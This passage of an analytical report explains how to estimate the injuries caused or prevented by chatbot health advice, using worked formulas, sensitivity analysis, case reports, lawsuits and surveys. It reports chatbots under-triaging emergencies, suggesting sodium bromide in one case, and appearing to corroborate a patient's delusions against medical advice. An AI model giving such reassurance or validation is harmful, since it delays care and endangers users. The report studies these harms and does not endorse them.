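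Volunteers may also judge better than the people who consult a chatbot. In the 2022 analysis by Kopka and colleagues, participants were right in 62.5% of the cases where they felt certain and 52.9% of those where they didn't. *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (King's College London, 2026), a survey of 2,093 adults, found that 39% of those who had used a chatbot for health advice did so partly because they weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a doctor. Such users would probably do somewhat worse unaided than the average volunteer. But participants in the Kopka analysis felt certain in 79% of the cases they got wrong, and people who are wrongly certain may never ask a chatbot.

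### A web search

After their first answer, Levine and Mehrotra's participants searched the web for an average of 12 minutes and then answered again. The share who chose the right level of care barely changed, from 74.5% to 74.1%, although 640 people changed their minds. Of these, 329 gave up a right answer and 311 corrected a wrong one, a net loss of 18 right answers. The researchers could count both groups because each person made the same decision twice. Researchers can't count injuries this way because a patient can't go through the same illness twice.

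Searching online can also lead people to see a doctor. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* cites an American survey in which 46% of people who had tried to diagnose themselves online said what they found made them think they needed professional attention. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using their usual sources did as well as those using a chatbot.

However, a web search without AI is becoming a less realistic alternative. In the survey that Raynes and Maese report, 55% of recent users had got health information from AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's summaries. An analyst who uses web search as the comparison has to say whether that includes AI summaries.

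### Doing nothing

Some people would have sought no help at all. NOHARM, a safety benchmark for medical AI, also uses this as a reference point. *Public perception of NHS general practice* reports that half of 105 people in England who had symptoms early in the COVID-19 pandemic delayed seeking advice or never sought it, most often to avoid burdening the health service. The share may be lower outside a pandemic.

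*Pre- and post-home visit behaviors* asked 2,128 patients of an after-hours house-call service in Tokyo what they would have done without it. About 10% would have stayed at home, 41% would have waited for a hospital to open, and 49% would have gone to an emergency department or called an ambulance. Nine of the ten patients with severe illness would have sought emergency care. An analyst should therefore make a separate estimate for seriously ill people, who may be much less likely than others to do nothing. The Tokyo figures don't transfer directly to chatbots, because 71% of the patients were children and everyone surveyed had already decided to call a doctor.

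### A telephone line or a delayed appointment

*Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) compared 168,609 calls in which NHS 111 gave triage advice with 19,056 in which the caller hung up first. Within 72 hours, 18% of callers who received advice and 5.8% of those who hung up had gone to an emergency department with a problem that needed its facilities. Among those who went, callers who had hung up typically arrived two hours later than those who had received advice. The line may have helped seriously ill people reach care sooner, but those who hung up may have been less ill, and the researchers had no record of how urgent their problems were.

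A Canadian study, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, found that a symptom checker was right 73% of the time and could have caused harm in 2–3% of encounters. The paper cites similar figures for telephone triage, with a median accuracy of 75% and harm from under-triage in 1.3–3.2% of cases. But all the patients in the study had already come to a hospital or clinic, so it can't show how the symptom checker would affect people who would otherwise have wrongly stayed at home, the group with the most to gain from good advice.

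If the alternative is a doctor, the comparison must include the wait to see one. Suppose a chatbot immediately gives the right advice to 70% of people having heart attacks, who then get treatment after 1.6 hours, while the other 30% see a doctor and get treatment after 18 hours. By Boersma and colleagues' figures, treatment would save about 29 lives per 1,000 people. If everyone waited for the doctor, treatment would save nine, even if the doctor never made a mistake. For a slowly growing skin cancer, a day's wait makes almost no difference, and the doctor's greater accuracy matters more.

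### What users say they would have done

The best time to ask people what they would do without the chatbot is before they see its advice. Winn and colleagues report such answers from users of the symptom checker Buoy: 47% planned to see a primary care doctor, 9% to use urgent care, and 9% to go to an emergency department, while 34% were uncertain. Some of the uncertain users may have been planning to stay at home, which was not yet one of the answer choices.

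Wrong reassurance is especially likely to cause counterfactual harm to people who were planning to go to hospital. Marecka and colleagues cite two services, one run by an Australian health system and the other by a Portuguese insurer, that directed about half of these users to less urgent care. They describe the Australian redirection as safe, but any seriously ill people among those redirected would have been better off without the advice.

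Surveys usually ask people to look back on their chatbot use. King's College London found that 15% of UK adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service, and 25% had used one in addition to contacting a service. Among people who had used a chatbot for health advice, 21% had decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's response.

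The 14% of recent American users who skipped a visit answered a more precise question. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, they were asked about a provider "you otherwise would have seen". The question addresses counterfactual behavior, but covers only visits that AI prevented. To estimate the net effect, researchers would also have to ask about visits that people made only because of AI. King's College London came close, finding that 76% of users said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice, but nobody knows how many of them went, or would have gone anyway.

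### When care is hard to reach

The likely alternative depends heavily on money and access. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. KFF found that 38% of users under 30 said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. In the UK, where NHS care is mostly free, a quarter of users told King's College London that they were waiting too long for care.

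If someone would have stayed at home without the chatbot, its wrong advice to stay at home causes little or no additional harm. But a person who takes a dangerous dose because a chatbot suggested it is worse off than if they had done nothing. Where people have little access to care, net harm may therefore come mainly from errors of commission, even if most of the chatbot's errors are omissions.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that a missing referral does the most harm where clinicians are hard to reach. They found that 56 of the 128 high-risk conversations they read lacked a needed referral or played down the urgency. Their argument holds for gross harm, but whether it holds for net harm depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. Suppose a mother stays at home with her sick child after a chatbot reassures her. If she would otherwise have made the four-hour trip to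 hospital, the chatbot has made the child worse off. If she would have stayed at home without the chatbot's advice to go, it has failed to help but has not made the child worse off.

Relying on net harm alone could justify a lower standard for poor people, because almost any advice can look good compared with no care. Reporting gross harm as well would show that poor people were getting more dangerous answers. The net figure also needs updating when access to care changes. If a clinic opens nearby, the same chatbot could go from preventing injuries overall to causing them.

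### Two common mistakes

A fair comparison gives the chatbot and doctors the same cases, information and answer key. When Levine and Mehrotra gave their vignettes to 21 primary care doctors, the doctors chose the right level of care 91.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for laypeople before they searched the web. A common mistake is to compare a chatbot's score on vignettes with doctors' performance in real practice, where they can examine patients, order tests and see them again. This can make the chatbot look worse. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies in its test, while Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that American doctors miss or delay the diagnosis of 1.5% of heart attacks. The mistake can also favor the chatbot, for instance if someone compares a score of 95% on written stroke cases with the 17.5% of strokes that doctors miss or diagnose late.

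The other mistake is to assume that every user would otherwise have seen a doctor. In the heart attack example, all 1,000 people would then have gone to hospital without the chatbot, so wrong advice would keep 68 of them at home and right advice would help nobody. The opposite assumption, that all 1,000 would have stayed at home, makes the chatbot appear to send 400 more people to hospital and keep nobody away. With the 34% estimate, it sends 91 more people to hospital than would have gone without it. The analyst should therefore estimate what share of users would have chosen each alternative, calculate net harm for each group, and add the results.

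## Putting the numbers together, with the uncertainty

This worked estimate covers a million symptom conversations and counts the serious injuries that under-triage causes or prevents. It excludes over-triage and unsafe treatment advice. In the table, "measured" would mean the value was observed in real chatbot users, "borrowed" means it comes from data on other people or another service, and "assumed" means it is the analyst's judgment.

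| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, symptom conversations | 1,000,000 | Assumed | A round number, with one conversation per illness |
| p, share that are emergencies | 1% | Assumed | No company has published a figure |
| e, share of emergencies under-triaged | 15% | Borrowed | Close to the 16% that Sexton and colleagues found for urgent telephone callers |
| f, share of people who change their plans to match the advice | 65% | Borrowed | Close to Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher's 62% for telephone advice |
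| g, share who would have sought care at once without the chatbot | 60% | Borrowed | Near the low end of the 58–79% of emergencies that laypeople recognize in written cases |
| h, added risk of serious injury from the delay | 5% | Assumed | A guess at the average for all emergencies |

None of the six numbers in this calculation is measured. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, but those are shares of all assessments, so they don't support the 15%, which has to be a share of emergencies.

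The million conversations include 10,000 emergencies. In 6,000 of them, the person would have sought care at once if they had not used the chatbot. The chatbot under-triages 900 of these people, and 585 stay at home as a result. About 29 of those suffer a serious injury they would otherwise have avoided.

The other 4,000 people would have stayed at home. The chatbot correctly tells 3,400 of them to seek care, and 2,210 do so, which prevents about 110.5 serious injuries. Net harm is 29.25 − 110.5, or about −81, meaning about 81 fewer serious injuries than if nobody had used the chatbot.

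The figure of 29 leaves out 600 people whom the chatbot wrongly told to stay at home but who would have stayed there anyway. Correct advice would have persuaded 390 of them to go and spared about 20 of them an injury. Including those injuries brings gross harm to 49, which is N × p × e × f × h. An analyst has to state which count a published figure uses.

### The break-even error rate

The same steps in symbols are:

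Injuries caused = N × p × g × e × f × h

Injuries prevented = N × p × (1 − g) × (1 − e) × f × h

Both lines contain N × p × f × h, so subtracting the second from the first leaves that product multiplied by ge − (1 − g)(1 − e). Multiplying out the brackets reduces this to g + e − 1:

Net harm = N × p × f × h × (g + e − 1)

With these inputs, N × p × f × h is 325, and net harm is 325 × (0.60 + 0.15 − 1), or about 81 fewer injuries. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported an under-triage rate of 52% for emergencies. At that rate, net harm would be 325 × (0.60 + 0.52 − 1), or 39 extra injuries.

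Net harm is zero when e = 1 − g, which is 40% here. Since 1 − g is the share of people who would have stayed home on their own judgment, the chatbot reduces injuries if it misses emergencies less often than its users would without it. The number of conversations, the share of emergencies, the follow rate and the risk of injury affect the size of the net harm but not its sign.

The break-even rate differs between groups of users. According to an OpenAI figure reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. People whose only alternative at night is a distant emergency department may be more likely to wait. If g were 40%, the chatbot would prevent more injuries than it caused as long as it missed fewer than 60% of emergencies.

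### When an assumption fails

The short formula assumes that people are equally likely to switch plans whether the advice tells them to stay at home or to go. It also assumes that delay is equally dangerous for people who would have gone and for people who would have stayed. The separate counts of 29 and 111 need a third assumption, that the chatbot's errors are unrelated to what the person would have done. This table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the average error rate at 15% and the average risk of injury at 5%:

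| Change | Injuries caused | Injuries prevented | Net harm | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 111 | −81 | 40% |
| 85% follow advice to stay at home, 24% follow advice to go | 38 | 41 | −3 | 16% |
| Delay injures 7% of those who would have gone, 2% of those who would have stayed | 41 | 44 | −3 | 16% |
| Chatbot misses 5% of emergencies among those who would have gone, 30% among those who would have stayed | 10 | 91 | −81 | 40% |

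The 85% and 24% are based on what Symptomate's users said they intended to do. They include people who had already planned to do what the advice said, so they are only a rough guide to how many changed their plans. Records of actual visits also suggest that people often ignore advice to seek care. In one study in the review of AI triage tools, 53% of patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours.

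Delay may well be more dangerous for people who would have sought care without the chatbot, because worse symptoms push people to seek care. If the second and third rows of the table were both true, the chatbot would cause 54 injuries and prevent 16, so it would do net harm even though it missed only 15% of emergencies.

The last row is less of a concern because the net figure doesn't depend on the third assumption, as long as the first two hold. When a chatbot's misses shift toward people who would have stayed at home anyway, it causes fewer injuries but also prevents fewer, and the two changes cancel exactly.

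### Ranges, and which input matters most

A range should cover disagreement about definitions as well as sampling error. For five cancers, Newman-Toker and colleagues took the upper limit from studies that counted short diagnostic delays as errors, and the lower limit from studies that counted only long ones.

One-way sensitivity analysis moves one input to each end of its range while the others stay at their central values. The ranges in this table are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections:

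| Input | Range | Net harm at the low end | Net harm at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of emergencies | 0.3–3% | −24 | −244 |
| Under-triage rate | 5–52% | −114 | +39 |
| Follow rate | 35–85% | −44 | −106 |
| Would have sought care | 40–80% | −146 | −16 |
| Added risk of injury | 1–15% | −16 | −244 |

The follow rate, f, is probably below 65%, because it should include only people who change their plans, and 34% did so after wrong advice in the experiment by Kopka and colleagues.

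The share of emergencies and the added risk matter most for estimating the number of injuries. But the under-triage rate matters most for deciding whether to allow the chatbot, because it is the only input in the table that changes the sign of the result when varied alone.

Health economists express this second kind of importance as the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from knowing the truth before deciding. In their good-practice recommendations, *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis*, Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick (2012) call it the most appropriate way to present uncertainty about a decision. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the under-triage rate is 15% and a 30% chance that it is 52%. Allowing the chatbot would prevent 45 injuries per million conversations on average. If the regulator could learn the true rate first, it would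 block the chatbot if the rate was 52%. That would prevent 57 injuries per million conversations on average, so learning the rate would prevent about 12 more.

Learning the exact share of emergencies would have no value for this decision, because the regulator would allow the chatbot whatever the share was. The method also works for more complex models. *Value of Information* (2017) applies it to an estimate of HIV prevalence built from surveys, registers and expert beliefs, to find which inputs cause most of the uncertainty and how far new data would reduce it.

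### Repeated random draws

All the inputs are uncertain at once. Multiplying the low ends of all their ranges gives 0.2 injuries caused per million conversations, and multiplying the high ends gives about 1,600. Both results are very unlikely because every input would have to be at the same extreme.

A Monte Carlo simulation, which Newman-Toker and colleagues used, gives a more realistic range by drawing the inputs at random many times. One draw might have 0.6% emergencies, 30% under-triage, a 50% follow rate, 75% who would have sought care and a 4% risk of injury, which gives a net harm of 6. Another might have 2%, 10%, 60%, 50% and 2% for the same inputs, for a net harm of −96. The range to report is the middle 90% of the results after thousands of draws.

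The range for injuries caused can be calculated by hand if we assume that each input's range is a 90% interval and that each input is log-normal, meaning it is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half. The result is about 2 to 165 injuries per million conversations, with a median of 18. Chance adds comparatively little uncertainty. If the true average were exactly 29, the count in a given million conversations would usually fall between about 19 and 40.

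The result also depends on the shape of each distribution. Health economists usually choose a beta distribution for a probability because it can't go below 0 or above 1. *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management* does this, uses a uniform distribution (every value equally likely) for inputs with little information, and reports stable results after 1,000 draws. With uniform distributions for the under-triage rate (5% to 52%) and g (40% to 80%), the chatbot would do net harm in 27% of draws, compared with about 13% for log-normal distributions over the same ranges. Nobody has the data to choose between the two, so neither percentage is a measured probability that the chatbot is harmful.

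Most simulations also draw each input separately. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* notes that correlations between inputs are hard to specify and that analysts often ignore them. In a chatbot estimate, the follow rate and the risk of injury are correlated because both depend on how long a person must wait to count as following the advice. Drawing them separately can pair the follow rate for a delay of any length with the risk from a long delay, a combination that doesn't match any real group of patients.

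A simulation can't account for anything the formula leaves out, such as over-triage. Suppose the chatbot needlessly tells 5% of the 990,000 people without an emergency to go to an emergency department, and 30% of them go. Those 14,850 visits would cause a loss of about 21 DALYs, based on the earlier rough figures for scans and worry. Preventing the 81 injuries would avert about 380 DALYs if each were as bad as the stroke in the warfarin example. Over-triage at this rate would not reverse the central result, but it could if the chatbot's other benefits and harms were nearly equal.

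### Why multiplying averages misleads

Even if every average is correct, multiplying them gives the wrong total when the factors vary together from patient to patient. Suppose half of the 10,000 emergencies have obvious symptoms and half don't:

| | Obvious | Not obvious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Follow the wrong advice | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Injured by the delay | 8% | 2% | 5% |

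Using the averages gives an estimate of 49 injuries. But the chatbot makes most of its errors on the less obvious emergencies, where people are also most likely to believe it. Accounting for this would raise the estimate to 61 if delay were equally dangerous in obvious and less obvious emergencies. With the risks in the table, the estimate is 31, because the people who wait are mostly those for whom delay is less dangerous.

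An analyst who knows only the averages can't tell whether 49 is too high or too low. The remedy, as with case mix, is to calculate each group separately and add the totals. If nobody has measured a factor by group, the analyst can try a few plausible patterns, as in this example, and report how much the total changes.

### Bounds for inputs nobody has measured

When there is no direct evidence for an input, an analyst can calculate the result at the input's lowest and highest possible values. If g could be anything from 0 to 100% and the other inputs keep their central values, net harm lies between −276 and +49. Calculating these bounds requires no assumption about which values of g are more likely, so their midpoint is not a best estimate.

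Each further assumption narrows the bounds but gives critics something to dispute. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Manski, who calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". If the share of people with emergencies who would have sought care (g) is between 50% and 90%, net harm lies between −114 and +16. The chatbot does net harm only if g is above 85%, so a skeptic who set the upper limit below that would conclude that it does none.

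Writers on this method advise researchers to accept a weak conclusion when the defensible bounds are wide. That advice suits the chatbot estimate because several of its inputs are little more than guesses.

### Published estimates

No published estimate seems to complete the calculation of how many people chatbot health advice injures or saves. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, reports a lack of direct evidence on whether wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, hospital stays or deaths.

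*Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* is the closest attempt for chatbots. It applies the P1 and P2 of device safety to a chatbot talking to a user who may be suicidal. The researchers tested 14 open-source models on synthetic conversations that psychiatrists had checked, and used the rates at which the models missed danger signs to estimate both probabilities. P1 ranged from 2 in 100 million to 2.6 in 10,000, and P2 from about 7 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Multiplying the two low values and then the two high ones gives a probability of injury between about 1 in 700 billion and 1 in 400,000. The study provides no count of people at risk, so these probabilities can't be converted into a number of injuries.

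Other large figures count earlier steps toward harm. The monthly total from Draelos and colleagues counts unsafe answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that between 52% and 62% of users in each country had received at least one high-risk response. That share counts people exposed to risk, and it grows the longer people use the product, even if the answers get no more dangerous.

The absence of reported injuries is just as hard to interpret. No study in the review of AI triage tools reported a serious adverse event attributed to the triage. Three of the studies based their under-triage rates on 581, 877 and 126 assessments, 1,584 in total. Seeing no injuries in that many assessments is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1,900 per million, and the worked estimate is only 29 per million.

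Arguments that chatbots help also lack numbers. Reiter (2026) argues in *AI in Healthcare* that developers should be able to make chatbots spread less misinformation than social media, where anyone can post anything. This could benefit people who would otherwise have searched TikTok, but estimating the benefit would require knowing what those people do after watching a video.

A yearly total for ChatGPT can be calculated, but it would be too unreliable to quote as a finding, because the inputs come from different products, countries and kinds of patient, and some are guesses. If 6.5% of ChatGPT's roughly 280 million weekly health conversations concern new symptoms, as the Copilot data suggest, that is about 950 million a year. On the worked estimate, ChatGPT would then prevent 77,000 serious injuries a year if its under-triage rate were 15%, but cause 37,000 if the rate were 52%.

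Estimates of harm from doctors' diagnostic errors have varied widely too. Before Newman-Toker and colleagues made their estimate, published figures for serious harm in the US ranged from 40,000 to 4 million a year. In their editorial on that estimate, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues call for more real-world measurement of errors and harms rather than more studies based on assumptions and extrapolation.

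### A checklist for someone else's estimate

- Does the estimate count conversations, people or illnesses, and for which country and period?
- Is the error rate a share of emergencies or of all conversations, and does the analyst multiply it by the matching total?
- Does the final number count unsafe answers, people who acted on them, or injuries?
- Is it gross or net harm, and if net, what would people have done without the chatbot?
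- Is the risk of injury an added risk, or does it include people who would have done badly with prompt care?
- Which inputs did someone measure in chatbot users, and does the conclusion survive if the borrowed and assumed ones move to the ends of their ranges?
- Did the analyst calculate separately for groups that differ in several inputs at once?
- Does the total fit independent evidence, such as hospital or death records?

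## Estimating harm when outcomes are not observed

None of the six inputs to the worked estimate came from people using a chatbot, because hardly anyone can see both the advice and what happened afterwards. The chatbot company stores the conversation but usually doesn't know whether the user later went to hospital. Hospital staff know what was wrong with the patient but rarely ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot.

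Patients seldom volunteer that they have used AI. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, 66% of the 383 people who answered a question about disclosure had not told a doctor or other professional about their AI use. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey conducted through social media, 428 of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit (82%) answered "no" when asked about disclosure. The Polish researchers didn't confirm that the visits took place, so some respondents may have had nobody to tell. St Emlyn's, a blog on emergency medicine, suggests that patients keep quiet because they expect disapproval.

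A person harmed by reassurance may also never connect the harm to the chatbot's advice. If a chatbot tells a woman that her dizziness is from tiredness and she has a stroke two days later, she may remember being tired but forget the chatbot's advice. If she dies, her family may not know that she asked a chatbot.

The injuries that come to light are therefore an unrepresentative sample. People who died can't report what they read. The volunteers who donated their chat histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella were all alive at the time, so even tracing what happened to every one of them would miss people who had already died. Doctors and journalists also prefer unusual stories, so they are more likely to report a rare poisoning than a heart attack patient who arrives eight hours late and looks like many others.

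### Case reports

The best-known case is the bromide poisoning described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. At first he said he took no medicines or supplements. As he recovered, he explained that he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and had consulted ChatGPT. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per liter (the normal maximum is 7.3), and he spent three weeks in hospital.

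There is strong evidence that bromide injured the man but only weak evidence of what the chatbot told him, because his doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning. The man may have asked something different, and the doctors thought the swap he had read about was probably meant for purposes such as cleaning.

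Part of the conversation survives from a case of delayed diagnosis in Switzerland. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. He was having transient ischemic attacks, brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. During the second episode, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT replied that it was possible and usually temporary, and that he should inform his doctor. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, then called an ambulance when he had a third episode.

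The title blames ChatGPT for the delay, but the details make that uncertain. The doctor who performed the procedure had already told the man that the symptoms were harmless, but had also told him to see a family doctor or go to an emergency department if they came back. The man suspected a stroke and hoped that ChatGPT would give him a reason to avoid the hospital. Still, without ChatGPT he might have followed the doctor's advice to seek care. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, it answered yes and advised against delay. Scans showed no stroke, and the man went home two days later with no lasting deficit, so an analyst counting lasting injuries would record none, even though the case is good evidence that reassurance can precede a dangerous delay.

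Newer reports concern mental illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts in which a chatbot appeared to support a man's delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered his illness, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis who improved little on medication and came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. It is unclear whether his chatbot use worsened his illness or resulted from it.

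There are also vivid cases of chatbots giving good advice. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a Japanese man in his early sixties who thought his chest discomfort, toothache and cold sweat came from a dental problem or fatigue. A chatbot told him to contact emergency services at once, and repeated this when he asked again. He had his family call 11 minutes after the symptoms began, and doctors reopened his artery within two hours, but nobody knows how long he would have waited without the chatbot's advice.

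A case report shows that an injury or a rescue is possible, and sometimes how it happened. It can't show how often either happens, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended differently or how many similar injuries went unpublished. Ten published chatbot injuries in a year would mean 100 actual injuries if doctors publish one in ten, and 100,000 if they publish one in 10,000. Comparing the number of published injuries with the number of published rescues also can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, since doctors may be more likely to publish one than the other.

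### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can bring the chat history and the medical records together, because each side can demand documents from the other. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI over advice from ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called this "very likely another minor piece of the long story". Hours later, on July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him.

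The complaint alleges two kinds of harm. Dismissing the tenderness would be under-triage, but it delayed his care by only hours. ChatGPT had also told him for some time to stay in a recliner and limit his movement, and he says his doctors thought that immobility probably brought on the clots. If so, the advice to keep still was a harm of commission and matters more for net harm than the delay, unless his dizzy spells would have kept him in the chair anyway.

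These are allegations, and his lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote. According to the complaint, hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about health every day, but OpenAI's figure of that size is weekly. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that treating it as the full explanation for someone's medical decisions is too simple.

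The Next Web describes the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, but whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that two months before this case, a college student's family sued OpenAI, claiming that their son overdosed after ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers another suit, which concerns advice about mental health treatment.

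If one of these cases reaches a verdict, the court will decide whether the advice probably contributed to one person's injury. That would be better evidence of causation than most case reports offer. But the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of injuries, because people sue when the injury is severe, a record of the conversation survives and a lawyer thinks the case can succeed. A case may also settle before outsiders see the evidence.

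### Incident databases and hazard lists

Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes two of the several websites that collect reports of harm from AI. The Human Line Project publishes stories from its readers and the media. The AI Incident Database is larger but less carefully edited. Most people have never heard of either, so coverage is very uneven. The AI Incident Database groups articles into incidents but stores each article separately. The bromide case has several articles, so anyone who counts articles will count the same man more than once.

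Some entries involve no injury. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that includes the entry *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice*. It describes a Penn State study in which chatbots answered about 76% of everyday health questions correctly. The monitor's AI-generated explanation classifies the study as a "hazard", meaning harm is plausible but has not occurred. Adding up such entries to estimate harm would treat error rates as evidence of harm.

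ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Experts choose and rank the hazards partly by how severe and how preventable the harm could be. The ranking is a reason to investigate chatbots, but it doesn't mean they injured more people than the technologies ranked below them.

### Who has to report an injury

Makers of medical devices must tell regulators about serious injuries. In the US, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. In the EU and Great Britain, the usual limit is 15 days, or 10 for a death. Patients can also send reports, through MedWatch in the US and the Yellow Card scheme in the UK.

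These duties cover only devices. In all three places, a symptom checker sold for triage will usually qualify as a device, but a general assistant usually won't if its maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Device law then doesn't require anyone to report an injury that follows the assistant's advice. Health products such as ChatGPT Health are harder to classify. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment but, as The Next Web points out, also invites users to upload their health records, and regulators can consider a company's marketing as well as its disclaimers.

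Reiter writes that no comparable reporting requirement exists for chatbots. This is broadly true of device law, but since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system causes indirectly, which seems to cover a user who stayed at home with a heart attack on a chatbot's advice. In practice, companies seldom hear about such injuries, so they can report few of them.

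Reiter wants governments to make companies report safety problems and to make reporting easy for users. This would uncover more cases and might reveal a new danger sooner. To estimate the injury rate, regulators would also need the number of health conversations and some idea of how many injuries go unreported.

### Asking users and patients

A well-designed survey can measure more than most have so far. In the Saudi survey, 22% of respondents said they had postponed a doctor's visit because AI reassured them, and 25% said they had sought care because AI recommended it. The American surveys did not ask about both kinds of decision. The two Saudi groups are nearly the same size, but the survey can't show which was sicker.

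A follow-up survey would contact users a week and a month after a conversation and ask what happened. Its main weakness is that injured people may reply at a different rate from everyone else. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are injured, and 20% of the injured and 40% of the others reply. The researchers would hear from 4 injured people and 392 others and estimate an injury rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 2%. If anger made the injured more likely to reply than the others, the estimate would be too high. Checking death records for everyone who doesn't reply would at least identify those who died.

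Emergency departments could ask every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it advised and whether they waited because of it. St Emlyn's recommends opening with a neutral question, "Have you looked anything up about this?" The answers would give the share of emergency patients who had received false reassurance. To turn that share into a rate per conversation, an analyst would still need to know how many people in the area had asked a chatbot about similar symptoms.

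According to Reiter's summary, Olsen and colleagues searched existing Danish psychiatric records from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by strengthening delusions, and these made up less than 0.1% of the patients. Reiter also gives a figure of 1.5 million people, which is probably the population the service covers, because 38 in 1.5 million would be far below 0.1%. Neither the number of patients nor the 1.5 million is a count of chatbot users. The figure of 38 is probably too low, because it depends on patients mentioning the chatbot and staff writing it down. However, some of those patients might have become just as ill without the chatbot.

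### Working back from the injury

A case-control study starts with people who had a bad outcome and compares their earlier behavior with that of a comparison group. Suppose researchers interview 200 heart attack patients who arrived at the hospital more than 12 hours after their symptoms began, and 400 people chosen at random from all heart attack patients. They find that 40 of the late arrivals and 50 of the comparison group had consulted a chatbot first.

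The odds of chatbot use are 40/160 among the late arrivals and 50/350 in the comparison group. The ratio of these odds is 1.75, so people who asked a chatbot were 1.75 times as likely to arrive late. If the chatbot caused the whole difference, 0.75 of every 1.75 late arrivals among its users, or 43%, were late because of it. Users make up 20% of late arrivals, so the chatbot would account for about 8.6% of all late arrivals.

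This design needs no data from the chatbot company and is practical for rare outcomes. But the chatbot may not have caused the difference. People are more likely to consult one when their symptoms are vague, and people with vague symptoms tend to arrive late anyway. The researchers would have to compare patients with similar symptoms and ask what the chatbot told them, not only whether they used one. They would also miss anyone who died before an interview.

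Another approach is SPADE (Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error), which Newman-Toker helped develop to find missed diagnoses in hospital records. It pairs a symptom with a dangerous disease that doctors can mistake for something minor, such as dizziness with stroke. Researchers can look back from stroke patients to see how many had recently been sent home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness. They can also look forward from everyone sent home with that diagnosis and count later strokes. If strokes are common in the first weeks and then fall to a steady background rate, the early excess is probably strokes that doctors missed.

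The same calculation would work for chatbot logs linked to hospital records. Suppose 10,000 people receive reassuring answers about dizziness. If 12 have strokes in the next 30 days and two have strokes in each later month, the excess is ten strokes, or one missed warning per 1,000 reassuring answers.

That excess still measures missed illness rather than injury. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*, a study at one Japanese hospital, comes closer to measuring injury. Among 408 patients with confirmed strokes, doctors had diagnosed 49 late. The researchers then checked whether each delay had made the patient miss the time window for an effective treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug or aspirin. It had for 18 patients, so almost two-thirds of the delays did not make the patient miss any of the treatments they considered. A chatbot study could also count lost treatments,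 which takes less guesswork than judging how each patient would have recovered.

### Launches and outages

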